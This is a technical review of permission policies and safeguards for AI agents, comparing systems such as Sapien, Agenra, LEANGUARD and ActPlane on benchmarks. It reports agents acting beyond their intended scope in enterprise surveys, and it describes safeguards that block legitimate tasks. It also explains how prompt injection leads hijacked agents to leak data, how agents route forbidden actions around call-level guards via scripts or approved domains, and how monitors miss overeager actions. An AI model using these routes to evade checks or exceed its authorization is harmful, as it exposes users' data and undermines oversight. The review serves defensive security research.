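An agent can also lose work because it lacks a tool that makes another one safe to use. In a separate test with 1,000 requests, some tools required the agent to also call a particular safety tool. Without the safety tools, AgenTRIM refused the calls that depended on them and scored 0.834 out of 1 for using the right working tools. With the safety tools available, it scored 0.981, and the agent still broke none of the safety rules. An operator may therefore be able to restore lost work by granting permission to use a safety tool instead of loosening a restriction.

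### Sapien: rules for whole sequences

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A list of allowed tools has to include the payment tool, which lets the agent pay anyone any amount. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses policies for sequences of calls. For this request, the agent must first list the recent transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list.

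In Sapien, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have changed. If the request refers to a document, such as a to-do list, the policy at first allows the agent only to fetch it. After the agent fetches it, Sapien adds rules for the listed tasks.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with two Gemini models (3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). On AgentDojo, each model completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On 20 tasks sampled from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

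A simpler system, which only generated a list of allowed tools for each task, lost fewer tasks than Sapien on AgentDojo, at most two per model. But on Toolathlon it did worse than Sapien with three of the four models. Such a list must either allow a tool completely or withhold it, so the language model that writes the list often withholds powerful tools. In one AgentDojo task, the model withheld email to prevent leaks, but the agent then read the user's to-do list and found that it had to send a reply. Sapien allowed the email, but only to the person who had sent the list. Splitting the email permission by recipient helps the support agent's operator in the same way.

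### What a hijacked agent could still do

Most benchmarks measure security by planting injections and counting how often the agent obeys. A model that happens to ignore the injections can make a weak policy look strong. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume that the attacker already controls the agent and ask whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They decide each case as follows:

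1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If the policy permits the benchmark's own example of the attack, the attack succeeds.
3. If neither applies, a language model receives the policy and the goal and searches for a permitted sequence. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers decide any remaining cases by hand.

They also assume that the attacker can fool any language model the policy uses to check untrusted text. Like closure, this method measures what is possible rather than what is likely. It is weaker than a proof because the search and the people in the last two steps can miss a sequence.

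| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a list of allowed tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks per model | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon sample, 40 attacks per model | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

The Toolathlon attacks are harder to stop because they misuse tools the task needs. In one, the task is to plan a walking route across a campus, and the attacker wants the route to lead through a construction site. Sapien preserved nearly all the work on this benchmark but left between 15% and 37.5% of the attacks possible, so a small loss of work doesn't mean a policy has closed every path.

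Sapien also slows tasks down. On all 108 Toolathlon tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a task took 679 seconds on average, compared with 548 without a policy.

### Why policies block legitimate work

Many of Sapien's failures happened because the policy's author couldn't see the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Other policies left out a lookup tool the agent needed.

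Policies that follow a predicted plan also block legitimate work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests a system that predicts which tools a task will need and in what order. When the system blocked only tools missing from the plan, it stopped 16.2% of legitimate tasks. Most of these failures came from bad predictions, since at least 15% of the tasks needed a tool that the plan omitted. Enforcing the predicted order as well raised the share of legitimate tasks blocked to 31.1%, while attack success fell by only 2.2 percentage points.

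Sapien also enforces order, yet it loses far less. One likely reason is that its policies can let independent steps run in any order. The agent can also read the policy and try again after a refusal.

A permanent ban prevents the most useful work when the job needs the banned action. *LEANGUARD* describes a test on DTap, a benchmark of injection attacks, in which agents could read a customer's records but not change anything. Five Qwen models completed 12.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 53.1% without the ban. In telecom, where the tasks rarely involve changes, success stayed at about 75%. The ban reduced the success rate of attackers who gave the agent instructions directly from 57.9% to 5.9%, but largely because the agent could no longer do most of its job.

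### Agenra: how a wider permission can break a workflow

Some permissions can be used only a limited number of times, such as permission to send one email or delete one file. These limits can break a workflow that would exceed them, even when each call is allowed on its own.

Agenra is a policy language for such limits. Its checker goes through the permissions in the order the policy lists them and counts each call against the first one that covers it and has uses left. Suppose the first permission allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. The agent can delete A and then B. If the operator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The remaining one covers only A, so the agent can't then delete B.

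In the closure model, granting more permissions never reduces what an agent can do. That isn't true here, because using a permission takes it away. Choosing more carefully which permission each call uses up can't always prevent the problem. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent acts on A first. If the checker uses up the first permission, the agent can't act on B later, and if it uses up the second, the agent can't act on C. The checker has to choose before the agent requests either one.

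Shivakumar and colleagues tested changes to the two-file policy against six workflows that the agent must be able to complete. They also checked whether each new policy allowed a forbidden sequence, such as deleting A twice.

| Change to the policy | Workflows kept | Allows a forbidden sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the two permissions | 6 of 6 | no |
| Add a second permission to delete A | 6 of 6 | yes |
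| Remove the permission to delete A | 1 of 6 | no |
| Widen the permission for B to cover A | 4 of 6 | yes |

All four combinations occur because safety sets a maximum on the sequences that the policy may allow, while preserving workflows sets a minimum, as AutoCedar's floors do for single requests. A policy can violate either limit without violating the other, so an operator has to test for both. Checking calls one at a time would have missed the loss in the last row, and so would a single trial run that deleted B before A.

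Agenra can prove that a change preserves every workflow. It looks for a way to match the old and new policies so that whenever the old one has enough uses left for a call, the new one does too, and the remaining uses still match afterwards. If the match holds after every possible call, it holds for workflows of any length. In a test with 51 changes, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. The researchers wrote these changes, so the proportion that failed doesn't show how often real updates break workflows. Agenra also certified the one change taken from a real application, which raised its number of free messages from five to ten.

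If the operator of the support agent chooses a milder repair, such as replacing a permission with a fixed number of uses, the task list has to include how many uses each workflow needs and in what order.

### Helping an agent recover after a refusal

A refusal does little harm if the agent can find a permitted way to continue. *LEANGUARD* compares two kinds of refusal on 278 τ²-bench tasks, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. With a bare denial, the agent learns only that the call did not run. An explained denial includes the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

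| Measure | No restrictions | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that later went through | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The drop in task success was statistically significant only when denials came without explanations, and a direct comparison of task success under the two kinds of denial was inconclusive. There is stronger evidence that explanations help agents meet the missing requirement, since the share of denied actions that later went through rose from 5.5% without explanations to 9.1% with them. Most denied actions never went through, but the company's rules prohibit many of those anyway.

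Sapien's refusals also include an explanation, and their effect depended on whether the agent had another way to do the task. On the full set of Toolathlon tasks, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals. Those refusals mostly blocked the one change the task required, such as updating a payment, so the agent had no alternative.

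LEANGUARD can also correct a denied call itself. It searches for a similar call that keeps the user's intent and returns it with a proof that the policy allows it. Of 1,613 denials in the τ²-bench runs, 252 were due to argument values, and the search found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction sent a refund to the customer's original payment method.

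The researchers computed these corrections after the runs, so no agent received one. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The difference is encouraging, but agents may simply have found the correction more often in easier tasks.

### Asking only for the missing approvals

Some refusals are due to a missing approval that the user could give. Wang and colleagues' system keeps a graph of what the user has approved and what each approval depends on. Suppose a customer books flights for two passengers and then changes the second passenger's date. The system cancels the approval of the second passenger's flight but keeps everything that concerns the first. If the new flight costs $120 and the customer had set a limit of $100, the system asks the customer only whether to raise the limit for that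 passenger.

To keep requests short, the system leaves out any missing item that would follow automatically from another. If a check is missing a price, two values calculated from that price and a separate approval, the system requests only the price and the approval, because it can calculate the other two values itself. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the smallest request that covers everything missing. The answers may still lead to new questions.

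Parts of the system were tested separately on the airline tasks. The figures combine results from the same three models as in the Progent test, with 150 runs for each version.

| Version | Tasks completed | Runs with an unsafe change |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 64.7% | 49 |
| Check each call | 67.3% | 19 |
| Check, then ask for what is missing | 73.3% | 14 |
| Full system, which also remembers earlier approvals | 72.7% | 6 |

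Most of the improvement in completed tasks came from asking for what was missing, while remembering approvals mainly made the agent safer. Each airline task counts for two points of a model's score, so small differences may be due to chance.

Shorter requests matter most when the user will answer only a few questions. Wang and colleagues built a second test from recorded calls, changing the user's permissions or the facts before each call. With up to four answers, the full system finished 91.7% of cases safely. A version that requested every missing item finished 69.4%, and one that cancelled all earlier approvals after any change finished 37.5%. The researchers fixed the answers in advance, so the test doesn't show how patient real customers would be.

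### Automatic and human-checked policies

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) compares policies from two sources on AgentDojo. Its agents use diffusion language models, which draft a whole output and refine it in steps, and the system removes forbidden tools and arguments at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a set of policies in a single attempt. People produced another set by checking and revising a model's drafts over several rounds.

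The attacker could try up to 100 injections in each scenario and learn from the failures. No attack succeeded against the human-checked policies. The automatic policies failed in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three areas.

Restrictions still reduced useful work in some areas when humans had checked the policies. Under AgentDojo's standard injections, agents with these policies completed moderately fewer tasks than unrestricted agents in three areas and more in the fourth, travel.

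The human-checked policies also went through more revisions and test runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human judgment. A model given the same opportunities might have fixed some of its own mistakes. An automatic policy also costs about one to four cents and takes about five to nine seconds to generate, whereas few operators could have a person revise a policy for every task.

### Is over-restriction typical?

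The table brings together the main results. "Baseline" means the same agents without restrictions.

| Restriction | Test | Completed without it | Completed with it | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | τ²-bench airline, three models | 64.7% | 64.0% | unsafe runs fell from 49 to 33 of 150 |
| Progent | τ²-bench retail, three models | 78.6% | 57.0% | unsafe runs fell from 26 to 12 of 342 |
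| Authorization Closure Graph | τ²-bench airline, three models | 64.7% | 72.7% | unsafe runs fell from 49 to 6 of 150 |
| Authorization Closure Graph | τ²-bench retail, three models | 78.6% | 79.0% | unsafe runs fell from 26 to 2 of 342 |
| LEANGUARD, explained denials | τ²-bench, five Qwen models | 72.7% | 70.9% | no call forbidden by its policy ran |
| LEANGUARD, read-only | DTap, five Qwen models | 53.1% | 12.5% | direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% |
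| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo | baseline | above baseline | fewer successful attacks |
| Sapien | AgentDojo, four models | baseline | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks | ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks |
| Sapien | Toolathlon sample, four models | 45 of 80 runs | 43 of 80 runs | ruled out 62.5% to 85% of attacks |
| Human-checked policies | AgentDojo, diffusion models | baseline | moderately lower in three of four areas | no attack succeeded |

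Only rows with the same test and models are directly comparable. LEANGUARD's τ²-bench result, for example, includes telecom tasks and uses much smaller models than the Authorization Closure Graph's. The last column also mixes measures, since Sapien's figures count attacks that a policy would permit, while the DTap figures count attacks that agents carried out. LEANGUARD and the Authorization Closure Graph also use rules that people wrote or reviewed for each domain, which an operator with a new set of tools would not have.

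Blanket bans on actions that the job needs typically over-restrict agents seriously, but policies that fit the task do so only occasionally. Sapien and LEANGUARD's explained denials reduced completed tasks by about five per 100 or fewer on average, and PRISM lowered its agents' completion rate from 79.4% to 78.2%. However, the plan-based system blocked 16.2% of legitimate tasks, so fitting the policy to the task isn't always enough.

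Much of the loss of useful work is avoidable, since AgentSpec preserved over 20 points more retail work than Progent with the same number of unsafe runs. But tasks such as the billing request need a dangerous combination of permissions, so some loss will remain. The loss may be larger in real deployments than in these benchmarks, because benchmark tasks usually state clearly what the user wants, and a policy written from a vague request is more likely to be wrong.

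## When does a path stay open after a repair that was proved complete?

A correction set is proved to close every unsafe path only in a model of the tools, which consists of a list of permissions, the rules that connect them and the outcomes the operator has forbidden. If a tool can do something that the rules omit, an attacker may have a path that the checker couldn't find. Operators notice an overly strict policy because tasks fail, but a missing rule causes no visible trouble until someone exploits it.

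*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks each action against if-then rules just before it runs. One rule blocks any message to an outsider that carries sensitive data and was influenced by untrusted text, which is the support agent's leak rule in another notation. According to the paper, FORGE's guarantee holds only if the system intercepts every action before it takes effect, receives accurate facts about what has happened, and enforces a policy that matches what the user wants.

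### A missing link

The support agent reads stored copies of web pages, so its model has no rule leading from *w* to an outlet. Suppose the tool fetches the live page whenever it has no stored copy, and the operator doesn't know this. Since a request for a live page can carry stolen data in its address, a correct model would have a seventh rule, *w* → *O*.

Reading web pages now supplies both untrusted text and an outlet, so an attacker needs only *w* and *f*. The sets *wfe* and *wfp* are still unsafe but no longer minimal, because both contain *wf*. The minimal unsafe sets are *wf*, *tfe* and *tfp*.

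Removing *f* breaks all three. An operator who keeps *f* must remove *w* to break *wf*, and must then break *tfe* and *tfp* by removing either *t* or both *e* and *p*. The minimal correction sets are therefore {*f*}, {*t*, *w*} and {*w*, *e*, *p*}.

| Permissions removed | Closes every path in the old model? | Closes every path in the corrected model? | Tasks lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*, *p* | yes | no, *wf* stays open | 25 |
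| *f* | yes | yes | 35 |
| *w*, *e*, *p* | yes, but *w* is unnecessary | yes | 35 |
| *t*, *w* | yes | yes | 65 |

The repair that lost the least work, {*e*, *p*}, now fails. The agent still holds *t*, *w* and *f*, so a hostile page can make it open the customer list and send the names out in a web address.

The missing rule changes the verdict on only two of the 32 possible sets of permissions, *wf* and *twf*, and the solver recommended *twf*. Optimization makes the solver more likely to choose an affected set, because a minimal correction leaves the agent with every permission the model allows it to keep, with no margin for a forgotten rule.

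This mistake could realistically happen with web reading, because it looks like a harmless, read-only permission. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites doesn't solve the problem, because a trusted site may forward the request to another site. ChatGPT instead loads an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. In the support agent's model, this would split *w* into known addresses and all others, and only the others would be an outlet. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* describes a different limit. Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned, and the page warns that some risk remains. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a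 hole in that design.

A list of approved destinations can also hide a missing link. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent whose virtual machine could contact only approved internet domains, including an Anthropic domain that the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's other files through that domain to an attacker's account, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants every function the agent can reach through it, and added a filter that rejects requests made with credentials other than the user's.

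### Tools that do more than their descriptions

Operators often have to write rules from the tools' descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions with source code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. The paper's program uses a language model to check whether the two match, then whether they conflict, and a third step resolves any disagreement between the two answers. On 400 real tools with known answers, the program found 192 of the 197 mismatches, and 96% of its reports were correct.

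In the full collection, 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, were flagged for a mismatch between what they claimed to do and what they did. About 35% of the servers had at least one such tool, so an agent connected to three random servers would have about a 73% chance of including one. Most mismatches don't open an unsafe path. For about a quarter of the flagged tools, or 2.5% of the collection, the main problem was an undeclared side effect. One tool claimed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. An operator who believed the description would leave out the rule that makes the converter an outlet.

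The most common mismatch was a description that included functions missing from the code. This usually just makes a task fail, but it matters if the missing function is a safeguard. In one trading tool, the description said the user had to approve each order, but the code submitted orders directly. Requiring approval is one of the milder repairs, but it would not have closed any path here.

Other descriptions contain too little detail to model. In a survey of 10,831 servers, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) counted 3,093 cases with no description of what a tool returns. Without that information, an operator can't tell whether the tool brings private data or untrusted text to the model.

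### State that outlives a task

Granting permissions for one task at a time works only if the tasks share no memory or files. If the support agent keeps a file of notes, an instruction from an attacker's ticket can stay in that file until the agent has *f* and *e*, even though each task's permissions are safe on their own. A correct model has to combine the permissions of all tasks that share the notes, as it would for agents that exchange messages. The combined set contains all five permissions.

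*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates how easily information crosses between tasks. In one example, a user of a medical database tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition and later applies it to a request from another user who meant the calendar year, giving that user the wrong number of patients. Across three datasets, harmless requests like this changed later users' results in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers designed the earlier requests to conflict with the later ones, so these rates don't measure how often this happens in practice. The agents also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

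Cleaning each record before storing it reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in a shared Slack workspace. In one of the medical databases, where the stored records included program code, the rate fell only from 71% to 33%.

When an attacker is involved, the same weakness makes ordinary security tests less reliable. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents could resist attacks within a single interaction but still be vulnerable when hostile material stayed in storage until a later one. Reusable skills were the most vulnerable type of storage.

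Switching off the memory tool may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory, but some agents still passed the goals on through shared files. In another test it covers, with simulated users, separating each user's records kept those records from reaching other users. That would keep one customer's data from another, but it wouldn't protect the support agent from its own notes.

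### Paths longer than the check

The notes also make the path longer. A leak takes three calls when one session has all five permissions, but five when the tasks are separate: the agent reads the ticket, writes the note, reads the note, opens the file and sends the email. A bounded model checker that stopped at four calls would have covered the original agent completely but would miss this path. A checker with a much higher limit would also miss it if it started every task with an empty notes file.

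Raising the limit won't catch every violation either. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that some violations appear only when a monitor compares several runs. A monitor that checks each run separately must therefore either miss those violations or refuse some runs that comply.

### Tools that change after the proof

A proof can also go out of date. Suppose the operator removes *e* and *p*, and a colleague later adds *c*, which posts messages to a chat channel that outsiders can read. This creates two new unsafe sets, *tfc* and *wfc*. One run of the closure computation is enough to detect the danger, but someone has to think to run it.

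Suppliers can change a tool without telling the operator. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public MCP registry, which lists 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address, and 40.6% had done so while keeping the same identifiers. More worrying for a proof, 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so an operator can't use it to see whether the tools have changed.

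These percentages leave out servers that never published a second version. As a share of the whole registry, about 21% changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry for a shorter period, 89 days. According to the summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), only 8.6% of servers ever rewrote their descriptions, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. The 89-day study warns that rechecking only the servers that change often misses too many of the others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and periodically checking everything.

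The tools seem to change more than the registry entries. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its collection and withdrawn another 22.1%.

An operator can look for changes by calling a tool with the same inputs as before and comparing the answers. *ProbeID* (2026) did this for tools on 16 servers. Seven tools began to give different answers, although every server still reported the same version. In a separate test where a malicious tool replaced the original, the check reduced corrupted results from 6.3% of calls to 1.7%. But comparing answers can't reveal a new link that leaves them unchanged. The PDF converter would pass if it began to upload files but still returned the same text.

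### Effects that the enforcement doesn't see

A repair also fails if the agent can produce the same effect without the removed tool, as in the attack that saved a forbidden command in a script and then ran the script. Most guards check the agent's tool calls but can't monitor what a script does once it is running.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, moved enforcement into the operating system, where it can follow data through files and programs. In tests on 114 recorded coding sessions in which an agent broke a rule, ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three systems that check individual calls. Those three systems handled almost none of the cases in which a harmless-looking file hid the forbidden action.

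Even this deeper enforcement has gaps. On a benchmark of 361 office and personal tasks, an unrestricted agent behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, with policies that a language model had written from the task descriptions alone. Zheng and colleagues put the other 28 into three groups:

- The harm was in a chat message, so nothing happened in the operating system.
- The harm was in the content of a file, which ActPlane doesn't inspect.
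- The effect took place inside another service, such as a change to its database.

In the third group, the policy contained the right rule, but the agent reached the forbidden effect by a route that ActPlane didn't monitor. A better solver or a longer search would not have helped.

### Removing a safeguard

All the repairs rely on monotonicity, the assumption that removing a permission never opens a path. Suppose the support agent has a sixth tool, *k*, which checks whether an email's recipient may see the attached file. If *k* is missing, the email program skips the check. The set *tfek* is safe but *tfe* is not, so removing *k* opens a path that closure can't represent.

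A minimal correction set wouldn't remove *k*, because *k* isn't part of any unsafe set. But least-privilege synthesis could remove it. Every task still succeeds without *k*, so a program that tests tools by removing them would mark it as unnecessary. The operator can prevent this by making *k* mandatory whenever the agent has *e*, or by running the check outside the agent's tools.

Isolation can remove a safeguard in the same way. The virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork also keeps out the software that companies use to watch for intrusions. Anthropic lets administrators export activity logs afterward, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Permissions that run out after a few uses, which Agenra handles, can also break monotonicity for legitimate work.

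### The case for an explicit model

Supporters of formal repair can reply that these errors are a reason to keep improving the model. An operator who reviews permissions by judgment also relies on assumptions about the tools, but they are unwritten. In a formal model, each assumption is a specific rule that someone can test and correct. Once the operator of the support agent learns that web reading can send data, they can add one rule and run the solver again to get the new repair.

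Some evidence supports this. Zheng and colleagues showed their policy writer the 28 violations that ActPlane had missed in the coding test (a different 28 from those above) and let it revise its rules once. The revised rules handled 26 of them. Because the policy writer had already seen these violations, the test doesn't show how many new ones the revised rules would catch.

The operator doesn't have to wait for a failure, because adding a doubtful rule is always the cautious choice. An extra rule can make closure larger but never smaller, so the model may report paths that don't exist but won't lose any that do. The cost is lost work, which the solver can calculate in advance:

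| Added assumption | Minimal unsafe sets | Repair that loses the least work | Tasks lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | *tfe*, *tfp*, *wfe*, *wfp* | *e*, *p* | 25 |
| Internal files may contain hostile text | *fe*, *fp* | *e*, *p* | 25 |
| Web reading may send data out | *wf*, *tfe*, *tfp* | *f*, or *w*, *e* and *p* | 35 |
| Any tool may send data out | *tf*, *wf* | *f* | 35 |
| Any tool may do anything | each permission alone | all five | 100 |

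Distrusting the internal files doesn't change the repair, so the operator can add that rule without investigating whether an outsider could ever write to a file. Allowing for the doubt about web reading means losing ten tasks, so it is worth finding out how the tool really works. Distrusting everything leaves the agent useless. ActPlane's results show a milder form of this problem, as its cautious policies also triggered on 16% of the tasks that the unrestricted agent had done safely.

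This approach still requires someone to think of the possibility. An operator who has never considered shared notes won't add a rule for them, however conservative the rest of the model is.

### Tool labels and hazard analysis

Doshi and colleagues propose two ways to make such omissions less likely. One is to adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and autonomous vehicles. It looks for harm that arises from interactions between parts, even when no single part has failed. For an agent, it works as follows:

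1. List everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it.
2. List what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss.
3. Work out which behavior of the system could cause each loss.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn the requirements into precise rules about data and the order of tool calls.

The calendar agent's user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private details, and a rule to prevent it blocks private data from emails. The other people at a meeting value timely news, so the agent has a duty to notify every attendee of a change. Someone who looked only for attacks would probably miss that duty.

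The other proposal is to require labels on every MCP tool. The protocol currently offers only a few optional hints, which programs are advised not to trust. Under the proposal, each server would label its tools with at least what they can do (such as read, write or execute), whether the data is confidential, and whether the output is trustworthy. These labels cover all three ingredients of the support agent's leak, so a program could generate many of the model's rules automatically. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the system could ask the user to confirm the call.

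Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent. Without the new rules, the checker quickly found a sequence that leaked private data in an email. With them, it found no violation among sequences up to its length limit, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. They haven't yet tested whether developers would label real tools correctly.

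The labels also have to be true. Under the proposal, labels would come only from trusted suppliers or someone would certify them, and programs might eventually check some of them against the code. The program that Shi and colleagues built to compare descriptions with code is a step toward this. But a true label can still be too coarse. A developer could reasonably label a web reader "read-only", and a model built from that label would again leave out *w* → *O*.

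## How do practitioners weigh lost usefulness against closed risk?

In the software that researchers have measured, developers often grant a program far more access than it needs, and most let agents run tools without asking anyone. These measurements are better evidence than surveys of how practitioners weigh usefulness against risk, because surveys record only what people believe, or want to report, about their own systems.

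### What developers build

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand. These are ordinary programs rather than agents, so the researchers could tell from their code which permissions they need. They used an analysis tool to compare these with the permissions the developers had granted, and found that 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed. On average, an application held about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two.

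The average is high largely because of wildcards, which grant every operation of a service. A wildcard for Amazon's file storage, for example, grants 106 permissions. Developers use wildcards to save time, since Amazon offers hundreds of services and its documentation often doesn't make clear which permission an operation needs. The excess was also about 27 times as high when all the functions in an application shared one policy as when each had its own. This supports granting permissions separately for each task. An agent's needs are harder to predict than an ordinary program's, so its operator has even more reason to grant too much, but this study didn't measure agents.

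Developers of agent software seem to prefer controls that don't interrupt the work. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. Most (90.8%) log at least some activity, which can help an operator investigate a leak but can't stop one. Most (77.2%) also have a way to switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% make a tool call wait for a person's approval.

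An application can ask its user to confirm a dangerous call before forwarding it to the server. The server can also send a question for the application to show the user, if the application supports this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of 41 popular open-source applications and developer toolkits have no approval step by default, and that about 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no confirmation step of their own. The study counts a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

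They then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in the group. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without enforced human approval. Some server authors leave out confirmation prompts because they expect the application to provide them, but many applications don't.

Yao and colleagues also calculated the effects of a more cautious default, in which every application asks for approval unless the server has labeled the tool as safe. The share of unapproved pairs would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, but users would also see many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that a scanner had flagged as possibly destructive but that were actually harmless, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count combinations of software under default settings, so they don't measure how many real calls go unapproved.

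### What organizations report

The surveys agree that agents are gaining authority faster than their owners are gaining control, but companies that sell security products paid for several of the surveys. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take some actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes.

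The survey came from Illumio, a security company, and covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). In it, 69% of respondents said limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organizations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits if readers believe this claim, but the claim fits what Yeboah-Duako and Datta found in code.

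Other surveys show a similar gap. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI can act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control. The security company Cequence and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) reported that 94% of enterprises trust that their agents don't have excessive permissions, but only 33% enforce this.

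Surveys are much less useful for estimating how often agents cause harm. In an EMA survey, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). In Illumio's survey, 76% had had at least one security issue or warning sign within a year. The news agency AAP reported a figure of 98% for disruptive incidents, from an Economist Enterprise study supported by the security company Rubrik. The figures probably differ because the surveys counted different things. Illumio's list of issues, for example, includes bad advice that would have created a risk if someone had followed it. None of these figures gives the probability of an expensive breach, which an operator would need to compare costs and benefits.

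### What Microsoft and Anthropic advise

In July, Microsoft (2026) published guidance on how agents accumulate permissions. A team gives an agent broad read access because its first job involves only reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than the new job needs instead of redesigning the role. Another common mistake is to give an agent an administrator role to get a pilot project running, then never revisit the role.

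Microsoft recommends basing roles on small units of work, such as "create a draft ticket", and separating read access from write access. It advises normally giving the agent a minimal role and adding permissions only for the duration of a workflow that needs them. It also recommends requiring a person's approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges. Granting permissions as tasks need them aims to avoid most of the lost work. The guidance includes no figures for how much work this saves, and no rule for deciding when a restriction blocks too much useful work.

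Microsoft also advises teams to analyze an agent's combined permissions, because roles that are each reasonable can together enable a harmful chain of actions. This is the problem of minimal unsafe sets, although the guidance doesn't describe how to compute them.

Anthropic has published numbers for one such trade-off. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. They could instead confine the agent to a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to configure, or switch off the prompts, which leaves no protection. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a third option, auto mode, in which a language model judges the riskier actions instead of the user.

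Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, then a slower stage reasons about them and allows those it classifies as harmless. The table shows how often each version blocked harmless actions from real use, and how often it missed overeager actions, which are dangerous and go beyond what the user had authorized.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
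|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic chose the second version. For every 10,000 harmless actions, it blocks about 40 instead of 850, but it misses about one in six overeager actions instead of one in fifteen. A false alarm rarely makes a whole task fail, because the agent learns why the action was blocked and can usually find another way. The test had only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

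Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all prompts, but it may be a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

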